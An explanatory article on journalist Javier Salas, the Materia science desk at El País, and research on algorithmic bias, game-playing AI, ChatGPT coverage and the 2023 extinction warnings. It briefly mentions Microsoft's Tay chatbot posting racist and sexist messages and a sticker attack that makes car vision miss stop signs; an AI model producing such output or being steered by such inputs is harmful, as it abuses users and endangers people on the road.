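# Javier Salas's reporting on artificial intelligence and algorithms in El País

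## Javier Salas's career and the kinds of text he publishes

Javier Salas is a Spanish journalist who writes about science, health and technology for the newspaper El País and helps to edit its coverage of those subjects. His work there includes reporting on artificial intelligence (AI) and algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers use to sort, label or recommend things. He came to these topics as a science reporter. Before El País, he worked at the daily Público, the website of a television news service, and Materia, a science news site he founded with six colleagues in 2012. His most widely read work is an illustrated account of how the coronavirus travels through indoor air, for which he and his co-author won three prizes in 2021.

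The fullest outline of his career is *Javier Salas*, a short profile on CASW Showcase, a site where the American Council for the Advancement of Science Writing presents prize-winning journalism. According to the profile, he has worked in mainstream media for more than fifteen years, was part of the founding team of Público, worked for the website of Informativos Telecinco (the news service of the television channel Telecinco), and has worked in both the science and technology sections of El País since 2014. The profile's heading gives his title as "Science, Health, and Technology Editor", but its first sentence describes him as deputy editor for the same three subjects. Deputy editor is probably more exact, but either title may be out of date. The profile is undated, but it lists prizes from 2021, so it dates from that year or later.

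### Materia and the science desk of El País

Patricia Fernández de Lis and her colleagues started Materia after the newspaper Público closed its print edition and they lost their jobs. She had run Público's science section, which she said filled four to six pages a day. In a 2013 interview with the science magazine Mètode, she said readers had written to ask that science not disappear from the press. The team decided to carry on alone because they expected no other outlet to give science as much space. They chose the web because Spanish had plenty of science blogs but little science news online. She was sure that the audience existed, and said that on the day Spain won the football World Cup, an article about a European Space Agency mission was still the seventh most read on Público's site.

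Salas and Fernández de Lis founded Materia with Manuel Ansede, Miguel Ángel Criado, Francisco Doménech, Nuño Domínguez and Daniel Mediavilla, according to Fundación BBVA's *Premios y Ayudas CSIC* (2021), the catalogue of a prize that the seven later shared. Materia ran as an independent digital project for two years. In 2014 its website became the science section of El País, which is presumably how Salas joined the paper. The Institute of Astrophysics of the Canaries (IAC), introducing an interview with Fernández de Lis, attributed the move to an agreement between El País and Materia. El País described the site as associated with the paper since 2014 in a promotional text for a forty-book science collection that Materia directed. The Barcelona research centre CRG keeps a copy of the text.

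It was largely a merger of two teams, since El País already had science reporters and popularisers with reputations of their own, as Fernández de Lis pointed out in the IAC's interview, *The Severo Ochoa award has given an impulse to excellence in science*. Asked about the section's rules, she named physics, biology, astrophysics, neuroscience, health and the environment as its subjects, but not computing. However, the IAC gave her title as editor in chief of science and technology, so stories about AI clearly belonged under the same editor. Besides daily news, the desk published a series on Spanish and Latin American researchers, astronomy stories that the IAC coordinated, logic puzzles, photo and video galleries, opinion and interactive pieces.

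How a news desk chooses its stories affects what a reporter's articles can show about his own views. López-Pérez and Olvera-Lobo (2015), in *Tratamiento de la información científica en las ediciones digitales de los periódicos*, compared science news in the online editions of four Spanish newspapers. More than 70% of the items concerned science from abroad, and the same high-impact journals, such as *Nature* and *PNAS*, recurred in all four newspapers. In 2014 El País began giving more prominence to Spanish science than the other three did. The researchers suggested that its new science section might be the reason, but did not test this.

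Salas was one of the founders of the Materia desk, which had a reputation for scepticism. The jury that gave Materia its prize in 2021 praised a "critical journalism" that went beyond announcing discoveries and pointed out the limitations of current science as well as its strengths. Fernández de Lis similarly described the work as an effort to tell the inside story of science, both good and bad. Neither a prize citation nor an editor's account of her own section is impartial, but the two agree on what the desk was trying to do.

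### The awards

In June 2021, Spain's national research council announced that Materia's seven founders had jointly won a 40,000-euro prize for the quality of their science journalism since 2012 (CSIC, 2021). The council and the BBVA Foundation had just created the award, and 114 candidacies competed for it and for a companion prize for researchers. The press note emphasizes the pandemic, particularly the race for vaccines, the mutations of the virus, and the immune system's fight against it.

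Salas's other prizes are all for one story from October 2020, which he wrote with Mariano Zafra and produced in close collaboration with the paper's graphic artists. By June 2021 it had drawn more than 12 million readers, making it the most read piece in the history of El País, and had been translated into numerous languages, including Chinese. It won an Ortega y Gasset award, a Malofiej award and the Kavli Science Journalism Award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Biographical notes usually list the Kavli award first. The Kavli Foundation's *Celebrating Science Journalists Around the World* lists the story as the gold winner for science reporting in a large outlet, one of eight categories. According to CASW Showcase, no Spanish journalist had received the award before.

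None of these prizes was for work on AI. They are good evidence that Salas can explain a technical subject to a very large public, but not evidence of what he thinks about algorithms.

### What each kind of text can show

The only writing by Salas available for this reference was extracts from the coronavirus story. His El País articles on AI were unavailable, including any from 2017 and 2018 on biased algorithms and any on the extinction warnings of 2023. A limited search found no interview, talk or post in which he discusses AI, which is weak evidence that none exists.

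What such texts could reveal about Salas depends on their kind. Reports on single studies are the staple of a science desk, and they combine statements from several people. One example is a story on the errors of computer vision that Domínguez (2018), who co-founded Materia with Salas, wrote for El País. He reported that a self-driving car fails to recognise a stop sign more than 60% of the time when someone has put a sticker with the word "hate" on it. The finding came from researchers at several US universities, who had published the test that April. Domínguez also quoted José Manuel Molina, who remarked that people are made to identify faces, and so see them in clouds and in stains on the wall. Domínguez himself chose what to include and in what order. He opened with a human driver, who would understand the defaced sign and stop, and followed with cases in which machines mistook a toy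 turtle for a rifle and Black people for gorillas. A reader can fairly conclude from these choices that he thought the errors important and the contrast with human sight the best way to explain them, but not whether he thinks such cars belong on the road.

A report by Salas would have to be read in the same way. His contribution lies in which study he chose, whom he called for comment, what he put in the first paragraph and whether he kept the researchers' caveats. Even the choice of study is weaker evidence of his convictions than it looks. If four competing newspapers draw on the same few journals, their science desks will all receive a striking paper on a biased algorithm at about the same time, and the reporter who covers it may simply have been free that morning. A long run of articles on one theme, at a time when rival papers were ignoring it, would be much stronger evidence than a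 single article, which proves very little. Headlines need particular caution because, at most newspapers, someone other than the reporter may write or change them.

An explanatory feature gives the writer more freedom because its contents don't have to follow a single study. In *A room, a bar and a classroom*, Zafra and Salas used a tool by the atmospheric chemist José Luis Jiménez to estimate the likelihood of infection in three everyday settings, according to the safety measures in place. They also included figures on actual outbreaks. Nightclub outbreaks infected an average of 27 people each, compared with six for family gatherings, and schools accounted for only 6% of the outbreaks that Spanish health authorities had recorded. They explained that the risk in a classroom depends above all on whether the first person infected is a pupil or the teacher.

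Zafra and Salas write much of this in their own voice. When they wrote that "we now know" that shouting and singing in badly ventilated rooms raise the risk, they vouched for the science themselves rather than citing an expert. They also framed the problem practically, saying that the danger is greatest indoors and that people can reduce it by using every available measure together. A feature can therefore show what a journalist accepts as established and what he believes readers ought to do about it, which a short news report seldom does.

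The coronavirus story has two authors, and the joint byline doesn't show who wrote which sentence. The English text is also a translation. The Spanish headline begins with *un salón*, a living room, where the English has only "a room". That loss is trivial, but an argument about framing often depends on a single word, so anyone making one about Salas should work from the Spanish. One story about a virus is also too little evidence to expect his AI reporting to follow the same pattern of a measurable hazard with practical remedies.

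Interviews make it easiest to mistake someone else's views for the journalist's. CSIC credits Materia with one of the first interviews with Katalin Karikó, whom it calls the mother of the RNA vaccines against Covid-19. Readers of such an interview learn what Karikó believes, but they learn about the interviewer only whom he or she thought worth interviewing and which answers seemed to need a follow-up question. Even a hostile question is poor evidence of a hostile opinion, since good interviewers raise objections they do not share. If Salas interviews a researcher who expects AI to end humanity, or one who finds the idea absurd, that view belongs to the researcher.

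Journalists are more likely to share their own opinions when they are the ones being interviewed. In the IAC interview, Fernández de Lis was asked what she would change in Spain's science policy. She replied that judging it was not her job as a journalist, but then said that a country that raises and cuts its science budget with the state of the economy cannot have a stable research system. Her initial reluctance helps to explain why news pages are a poor place to look for a journalist's opinions, because she regards keeping them out as part of the job. Yet her criticism reveals more about her view of research funding than a year of articles on the subject might. A few sentences of that kind from Salas would show more of his opinions about AI than a large collection of his reports.

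A journalist also states his own views plainly in signed opinion, meaning columns and analyses in which he argues in his own name. The El País science desk publishes opinion alongside its news. Readers of a signed piece don't have to infer the writer's view from his emphasis or choice of subject, but that view may not tell them what he thinks about other subjects. A columnist who calls for audits of biased software might hold any view on existential risk from AI (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future). He may think extinction likely, think it a distraction, or never have considered it. His views may also have changed since he wrote, because the technology has moved so fast. Someone who wrote about AI in 2018 had in mind systems that could label photographs and rank search results, and he may well think differently about the agents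 of 2026.

Talks and social media posts are also first-person and usually less guarded, but they are shorter and easier to misread. A journalist who posts a link to an article may think it worth reading, or may just be being kind to a colleague who wrote it. A recording of a talk is a much better source than an event organiser's summary, which is in the organiser's words.

Salas's editing is the hardest part of his work to draw conclusions from. An editor commissions, cuts and checks articles without putting his name to them. Much of what Salas publishes is there because it is news, and he may think some of it mistaken, as any editor does who prints an interview with someone he disagrees with. He also shared responsibility for the section. Fernández de Lis was its chief editor when Materia won its prize in 2021, and she still held the post in ESMH's *Patricia Fernández de Lis*, a 2022 interview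 with the European Science-Media Hub. A reader could therefore attribute too little or too much to Salas. He may have shaped articles about AI that carry other people's names, and no reader could tell. Nuño Domínguez, with whom he had founded a news site, wrote the story about stop signs and gorillas for Salas's own desk, on a subject close to Salas's own, but it is evidence only of how Domínguez chose to write about AI.

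## His reports on biased algorithms and social media

Salas's articles on these subjects are unavailable, but the studies and incidents a Spanish science reporter could have covered between 2017 and 2019 are better documented. Some of that evidence was stronger than its headlines suggested, and some was weaker.

### The cooking study

In July 2017 Zhao, Wang and colleagues, computer scientists at the universities of Virginia and Washington, published *Men Also Like Shopping*, which examined whether software that describes photographs exaggerates the gender stereotypes in its training pictures. They were studying bias amplification, which occurs when a trained system is more skewed than the data it learned from.

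The researchers used two collections of pictures from the web. The first, imSitu, has about 125,000 images, each labeled with an activity and with who or what plays each part in it, such as the person who cooks in a cooking picture. They dropped activities that people seldom perform, such as wagging, which left 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images. The second, MS-COCO, is a standard test of object recognition and does not record gender, so they took the gender from the captions. They removed pictures whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman, and kept the 66 kinds of object that often appear with people.

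Their measure is a simple share. For women and cooking it is:

bias score = pictures of women cooking ÷ (pictures of women cooking + pictures of men cooking)

A score of 0.5 means balance between men and women. The researchers calculated the score for the training pictures and for the labels that the trained system gave to new pictures of the same kind. Amplification is the second score minus the first, for whichever gender was already in the majority. Women scored 0.66 for cooking in the training pictures and 0.84 in the system's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training pictures but only 16% in the predictions.

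The study's abstract is easy to misreport because the figures it gives for the same example, 33% and 68%, are gaps between the shares of women and men. The gap is roughly 67 minus 33 in the training pictures and 84 minus 16 in the predictions. In the training pictures, 33% is therefore both the men's share and, roughly, the women's lead. A reporter who took 68% for the women's share of the predicted cooks would have understated the result.

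The skew grows because the system predicts the labels together. It scores each activity and each pairing of an activity with a person or object, then picks the combination with the highest total. This is often useful, since a blurred object in a cook's hand is probably a spatula. But if most cooks in the training pictures are women, "woman" is also the safer guess whenever the person is hard to make out. Zhao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, simpler systems trained only for accuracy can learn to give the majority answer every time.

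The system made many stereotypes worse, but cooking was an unusually strong example, with an effect more than three times the average. Average amplification was 0.05 for the verbs and 0.036 for the objects, and only about 46% of the verbs showed any. The average was higher, at 0.072, for verbs where one gender already had at least 70% of the training pictures. Men's share of the people serving fell from 0.402 to 0.122, and "tuning", already 88% male, became entirely male. Men's share also rose by more than 0.1 for computer keyboards and mice.

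The researchers proposed a correction that changes how the trained system chooses its labels, without retraining it. The system first labels a batch of pictures in the usual way and counts the men and women for each activity. Where the ratio differs from the one in the training data by more than five percentage points, it penalizes the overused combination of gender and activity and labels the batch again, for up to 100 rounds. On the final test pictures, this cut average bias amplification by 40.5% for verbs and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy on the verb task fell only slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01%.

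That improvement requires little sacrifice, but it is modest. In the cooking example the men's share rose from 16% to 20%, still well short of the 33% in the training data. Even reaching 33%, which was the target, would have removed only the bias the system had added and kept the imbalance of the web pictures. The method also needs a large batch of pictures at once, which makes it awkward for an app that labels photographs as they arrive. The system gets the activity and the person right only about a quarter of the time, so it has to guess a great deal, and a more accurate one might rely less on stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues left open whether other systems amplify bias more or less than theirs.

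Visgraf's *The problem of gender bias in the depiction of activities*, a short note from a Brazilian computer graphics laboratory, links to articles about the study in *Wired* and the Brazilian outlet *Nexo*. Four years later, Gutierrez (2021) used the study as her opening example in *Algorithmic Gender Bias and Audiovisual Data*, presenting it as a story about an algorithm that associates women with kitchens. The original figures concern cooking, although knives, forks and spoons in the second collection did show a similar drift towards women.

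### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google's best-known labelling error came from its Photos app, which launched in May 2015 and sorted pictures into albums by what they showed. On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, found that the app had made a folder called "Gorillas" containing only pictures of him and a friend, according to Eticas Foundation's *Google Photos’ racist labeling*. Google apologised within days. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that Yonatan Zunger, the company's chief social architect, said it had also had trouble with "people of all races being labelled as dogs". Judging that defence would require error rates for each group, because a system that sometimes mislabels people of all races can still mislabel some groups far more often.

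Google blamed its training data, which had included too few photographs of Black people. It stopped applying the gorilla label and promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces. In 2018 *Wired* revealed what the fix involved, and Domínguez mentioned the error in El País that November.

The block was still there in May 2023. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes a test in which *The New York Times* put 44 pictures of people, animals and objects into the app. Searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, even though some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo app had much the same gap, and returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Either company may have changed its app since.

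Removing a label has some value because it stops the insult from reaching users, but it doesn't fix the part of the system that confused dark-skinned people with apes. If the software still has trouble telling some dark-skinned faces from apes, the same weakness could show up in other labels. Nobody outside the company can check, because the search that would expose the problem returns nothing. For the same reason, PetaPixel goes too far in saying that Google had fixed nothing. The test showed only that the company was blocking the words. Google may have greatly improved the underlying recognition and still not have trusted it enough to restore the labels.

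Google's explanation fits that reading. A spokesman said that the benefit of labelling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Leaving out the label is defensible in a photo album, since few people need to search for gorillas and a single repeat of the 2015 error would be ugly, but it would be a poor choice in software that needs the label, such as a program that counts wildlife. The cooking correction also works on the output, but it keeps every label in use, and anyone with the data can measure how much bias remains.

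Measured error rates for different groups came from other products. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Gutierrez cites this correctly, but elsewhere on the same page, drawing on a press article, she writes that accuracy for dark-skinned women fell to 35%. The press article was about the same research, and 35% was the error rate, so accuracy was about 65%, which is still poor.

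### Jobs, courts and hospitals

Labels on photographs do limited damage by themselves. Gutierrez is more concerned about similar systems used to help decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or a prison sentence. It is unknown whether Salas reported on algorithms in courts or hospitals.

Her account is useful mainly because it separates sources of bias that news stories tend to treat as one. Selection bias comes from unrepresentative examples, as when developers train face recognition on white men. Historical bias comes from records that are accurate but reflect past discrimination. Interaction bias comes from users. The Google Photos error looks like selection bias, so more varied pictures should help. More pictures from the web would not help with the cooking example, because the imbalance is in what people photograph and post.

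Several kinds of bias can also combine. Google's advertising system showed high-paying jobs to men more often than to women, and Gutierrez describes two possible causes. Google said that advertisers may choose to target one sex. The software may also have learned from clicks, in which case the effect would reinforce itself. If only men see an advertisement, only men can click on it, and the system counts those clicks as evidence that men are the right audience. This can happen without anyone intending to discriminate. A reporter would have to know which cause was at work before saying whether the advertiser or Google should change something.

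Researchers disagree about whether to remedy bias by removing sex and race from the data. Wachter-Boettcher recommends deleting demographic details and pictures because they let stereotypes in. Williams, Brooks and Shmargad argue that leaving out demographic details can make women invisible. Their argument seems stronger when the aim is to detect discrimination, since comparing error rates for men and women requires recording each person's sex. For a single hiring decision, deletion may still be sensible.

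### How Spanish newspapers covered AI and gender

Spanish newspapers seldom examined these questions closely at the time, according to two researchers at the Complutense University of Madrid. For *Periódicos digitales españoles e información sobre robótica e inteligencia artificial*, Tajahuerce-Ángel and Franco (2019) collected 384 online articles on robotics and AI from January 2017 to March 2018, including 104 from El País, 135 from El Mundo and 145 from La Vanguardia. They concluded that the coverage usually repeated sexist stereotypes.

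Some of their examples come from El País. One article described robot waitresses in an Indian restaurant as walking elegantly. Another reported a fight between giant American and Japanese robots in the language of a boxing match. A piece on whether a robot might become the next Shakespeare cited only male authors and quoted several male experts and one woman. The researchers also objected that most newspaper articles about sex robots treated them as a growing industry without discussing what the machines imply about women.

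Their best example of careful reporting came from a rival paper, La Vanguardia. In October 2017, within months of the cooking study, Mayte Rius explained there how algorithms can strengthen sexist stereotypes when their data leave out some groups or count others too heavily. She also recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had begun to post racist and sexist messages.

The analysis gives better evidence that stereotyped articles existed than of how common they were. Tajahuerce-Ángel and Franco do not explain how they picked the 384 articles or say how many were sexist, critical or neutral. Of the 19 press articles they cite, five fall outside the sample they describe because they appeared in other newspapers or were published too early or too late. One of the five is an El País magazine essay on "man and technology" from April 2016, which they use to show that the press writes as if everyone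 were a man. Their complaint about the language may be fair, but the essay cannot count as evidence about the period they studied.

Salas is not among the writers they cite. An El País article on the cooking study from the second half of 2017, or one on the missing gorillas from early 2018, would fall within the period they sampled, but there is no full list of the sample to check. They do cite a July 2017 article by his colleague Domínguez, who argued that there was too little data to predict people's sexual future with robots.

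Their findings would be weak evidence about Salas even if his articles were in the sample, because only 39 of the 384 articles appeared in science and technology sections. The rest came from general news, business and other pages, where a story about a robot waitress may have run as a curiosity from abroad. The criticism of El País therefore applies largely to desks where he did not work.

### False news and the flat Earth

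Social media raised a different problem because its software helps determine what people see. The best-known study of the period, published in *Science* in 2018, concerned false news on Twitter. Slides for a course on disinformation at UC3M, the Carlos III University of Madrid, summarize its finding that false news spreads faster than true news and reaches more people. The slides add that false news affects more people, which is a larger claim, because counting who passed on a story doesn't show how many readers believed it or acted on it.

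The evidence linking YouTube to belief in a flat Earth was thinner. Researchers interviewed 30 people at the flat-Earth movement's annual conferences in Raleigh, North Carolina, in 2017 and Denver in 2018. All but one said they had not previously considered the Earth to be flat, and the researchers came to see YouTube as the main cause of the movement's growth, according to South China Morning Post's *YouTube blamed for rise in number of ‘Flat Earthers’*.

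If those memories are accurate, they do not fit the usual idea of a filter bubble, in which people find only material that confirms what they already think, because these people said they had changed their minds. But people who travel to a flat-Earth conference are the most committed believers, and 30 interviews with them cannot show how many others watched the same videos and were not persuaded. Their recollections also cannot separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from the effect of the videos themselves or of a friend who sent the link. The study is a reasonable basis for asking YouTube what it recommends and to whom, but the headline's claim about a rise in the number of believers needed a survey of the public.

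A student thesis on disinformation by Sáez Alcalá, at the Miguel Hernández University in Elche, has an interview with a Javier Salas in its appendix. This may be the El País journalist discussing the subject at more length than a news report allows, but the name is common in Spain.

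## His coverage of language models, AI in science and extinction warnings

Between 2015 and 2023, AI went from an occasional story on the science pages to the subject of a statement about human extinction signed by company heads. CASW Showcase lists Salas's specialities as scientific, technological and environmental reporting, without singling out AI. His own articles on AI are unavailable, and the available El País pieces are by colleagues, outside contributors or unidentified writers.

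### From video games to Go

In February 2015 the science desk reported on DQN, a program that had learned to play 49 old arcade and Atari video games. It came from DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought the year before for almost 700 million euros. Miguel Ángel Criado, another of Materia's founders, explained in *Este programa juega mejor a los 'marcianitos' que un humano* (2015) that the program received the screen's pixels and a few general facts about each game, such as the moves it allowed, but no tips on how to win.

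DQN learned by trial and reward. For every screen it estimated what each possible move was worth in the long run, and it kept correcting those estimates towards this sum:

value of a move = points it earns now + γ × value of the best move on the next screen

The number γ is slightly below 1, so later points count a little less than immediate ones. Under this rule, a reward gradually raises the value of the moves that led to it. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall of bricks with a ball, DQN at first lost life after life. After a few hundred attempts, it learned to break through the side of the wall and send the ball over the top, where the ball kept destroying bricks while the paddle stayed still.

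Criado compared DQN's review of its past moves to what sleep does for the human brain. The comparison is loose, because the program trained on random samples of its stored moves while it was still playing.

The program beat earlier learning systems in 43 of the 49 games, and in more than half of them it scored over 75% of what a professional human player did. But it reached barely 10% of the human score in Ms Pac-Man and scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge. That game requires a long series of correct moves before a player scores anything, so a beginner who presses buttons at random has no reward to learn from. DeepMind's researchers said that games requiring longer plans were still a major challenge for every program of this kind. About five years later, in 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

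Criado's article is more careful than its opening, which describes machines displacing surgeons in operating theatres. At the time, surgeons still steered the surgical robots. Later in the article, he cited Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who was not involved in the research. Schölkopf said that Google made money by collecting people's data and using it to make predictions, so a small improvement in the method could be worth a great deal. His comment explains better than the game scores do why a search company would pay for a program that plays Space Invaders.

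Go was a much harder game. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board to surround territory, and a typical position offers about 250 legal moves, far too many for a computer to follow them all to the end. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, combined deep neural networks with a search technique. One network learned which moves were worth considering, first from human games and then from games against itself. A second estimated who would win from a given position. The search followed only the promising lines and used the second network's estimate instead of playing every line out.

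In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in London. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* presented the result as a decisive step towards artificial intelligence overtaking natural intelligence. The result was weak evidence for that claim, because Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. A biologist with a new hypothesis has to run an experiment, which may take a year and give an ambiguous result.

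Mathematics is closer to Go in this respect, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, searches for proofs using language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and then checks the results this way. It solved nine of 353 previously unsolved problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Science Media Centre España's *Pablo Haya Coll*. Other AI systems have gone further.

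### ChatGPT in El País

Most readers first met a language model in ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. *La prensa española frente a la inteligencia artificial* (Ortega Garrido, 2024) is the closest study of how El País covered it. Ortega Garrido, a linguist at the University of Bergamo, collected thirty news stories, six opinion articles, three interviews and one editorial, about 40,000 words in all. He describes this as practically everything the newspaper published about ChatGPT in its first year.

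He then used a program called Sketch Engine to find words that were unusually common in those texts compared with a collection of general Spanish from the web, dating from 2018. His figures fit the program's standard score:

score = (uses per million in El País + 1) ÷ (uses per million in general Spanish + 1)

"Deepfakes", meaning fake video, images or audio made with AI, appeared six times, or 129.5 times per million words and punctuation marks. It scored 129.6 because the word was almost absent from the general collection. "Algorithm" appeared 31 times but scored only 55.8 because people were already using it elsewhere. A high score can therefore mean that a word was new rather than that the paper wrote about it a lot.

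Ortega Garrido chose 23 single words and a list of phrases as representative, and found that many more had negative associations than positive ones. He also read them in context, because a word like "share" sounds friendly even when the text is about sharing personal data. Security was the most frequent theme, followed by the effect on jobs. Some articles also discussed the lack of regulation and the problem of who counts as the author of a machine's text. He concluded that El País stressed the dangers of the technology but also covered its advantages.

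The general tilt is plausible, but the counts are very small. "Risk of artificial intelligence" and "advantage of artificial intelligence" each appeared three times. "Existential threat" and "threat to humanity" each appeared twice, which doesn't suggest that the newspaper was preoccupied with extinction. Some of the words he treats as signs of worry may even express the opposite, since a writer who calls other people catastrophists or complains of "digital hysteria" usually thinks they are exaggerating. One of the opinion articles he quotes, by a lawyer, divides the debate into apocalyptics who see only dangers and utopians who see only opportunities, without endorsing the apocalyptics.

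All five El País articles that Ortega Garrido cites appeared between 21 and 25 November 2023, around the time OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. If many of the other 35 texts come from the same days, the study describes one busy news week better than the whole year. Forty texts is also a low total for a national newspaper on such a popular subject. He found no revealing differences between news and opinion, but with seven opinion pieces, including the editorial, he could have detected only a very large difference.

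Salas is not among the five writers cited, but the study has no full list of its texts, so it may still include his work. Ortega Garrido suggests comparing several newspapers over the same period, which would show whether El País was unusually worried. Other researchers have worked on parts of that comparison. *ChatGPT* (González-Arias and López-García, 2023) covers opinion in five newspapers during the first 100 days after the chatbot's launch, and *Periodismo e inteligencia artificial* (Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos, 2024) examines how the general Spanish press treated chatbots.

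Much of what a careful reporter could write in 2023 about the limits of these systems is now out of date. ChatGPT made mistakes in simple arithmetic then, but language models now help prove new theorems. It also invented facts and references, a problem that has lasted longer. AlphaProof Nexus can discard a false proof because its checker rejects it, but no such checker exists for a paragraph about somebody's life. In one of the articles in the study, Llaneras warned that giving these algorithms more freedom caused alarm. Companies have since given them much more freedom by building agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

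Bias has also persisted. Science Media Centre España describes research in *PNAS* in which language models reinforced gender bias at successive stages of hiring, from writing a CV to drawing up the shortlist, and in their salary recommendations. The researchers used audit experiments, which typically compare how a system treats applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's sex. This is the same kind of harm as Google's system showing job advertisements more often to men, but bias that enters at several stages can accumulate, so checking only the shortlist would miss part of it.

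### The two warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released the week before. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation.

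The second warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit. Its one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the heads of three leading companies: Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who eight years earlier had explained to Criado how a program learned Breakout. None of the three had signed the March letter, and no major laboratory stopped training in response to it. The May statement was easier for the three executives to accept because it proposed no pause or other specific measure.

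The call for a pause had a mixed reception in Spain. El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) included both people who shared the alarm and people who were wary of too much of it. One interviewee had a much more immediate worry than extinction, which was that internet trolls, once rather stupid, now had an assistant that did the job perfectly. The newspaper illustrated the danger with three fictional images that took a group of political satirists 48 hours, 600 photos and several AI programs to make. The alarm was justified on this point, because anyone can now get a convincing fake from one typed sentence.

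In an opinion article published in El País on 3 May, Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the pause questionable. The article also reached readers outside the field through a review, *La pausa en la inteligencia artificial* (2023), in a Spanish journal for primary-care paediatricians.

The main objection to both warnings is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued this within days of the March letter. Gebru had earlier helped measure the errors of face-analysis software on darker-skinned women. The four pointed to worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They said the letter described AI as if it had a will of its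 own, when the people and companies building it were responsible. Critics often add that such warnings promote AI by making it seem very powerful.

The usual reply is that governments can deal with both. Independent tests before release, duties to report incidents and legal liability would all help against biased hiring programs as well as systems that nobody can control. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms. This weakens the objection as a claim about public opinion, but it is less evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where time spent on one subject is taken from another.

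The objection is stronger against particular proposals than against the warnings in general. A pause in training models larger than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 in use, along with the hiring programs and advertising systems already on the market. People worried mainly about these existing systems had good reason to think the March letter focused on the wrong problem, but much less reason to oppose independent safety tests.

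### Interviews and the question of extinction

Salas is not known to have given his own view on whether AI could end humanity, and no interview by him with an AI researcher or a critic of the technology has been confirmed. His opinion can't be inferred from this absence, since he may have found the warnings convincing, thought them a distraction or left the subject to colleagues.

El País published at least one article on existential risk that drew on comments from the Cambridge economist Edoardo Gallo. A notice from the University of Cambridge Faculty of Economics summarises his comments but does not name the reporter, so the article cannot be attributed to Salas.

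Gallo thought the risk worth discussing because new technology of this kind is so uncertain. He said that we have very little idea of the probabilities, but he was fairly sure that the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next hundred years was very low, though clearly not zero. A person can consistently believe that a probability is small without knowing how small, but the priority the risk deserves depends heavily on its size. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is equivalent on average to eight million deaths, which would justify a large public effort. A one-in-a-billion chance is equivalent to eight deaths, and almost any present harm from AI would deserve attention first.
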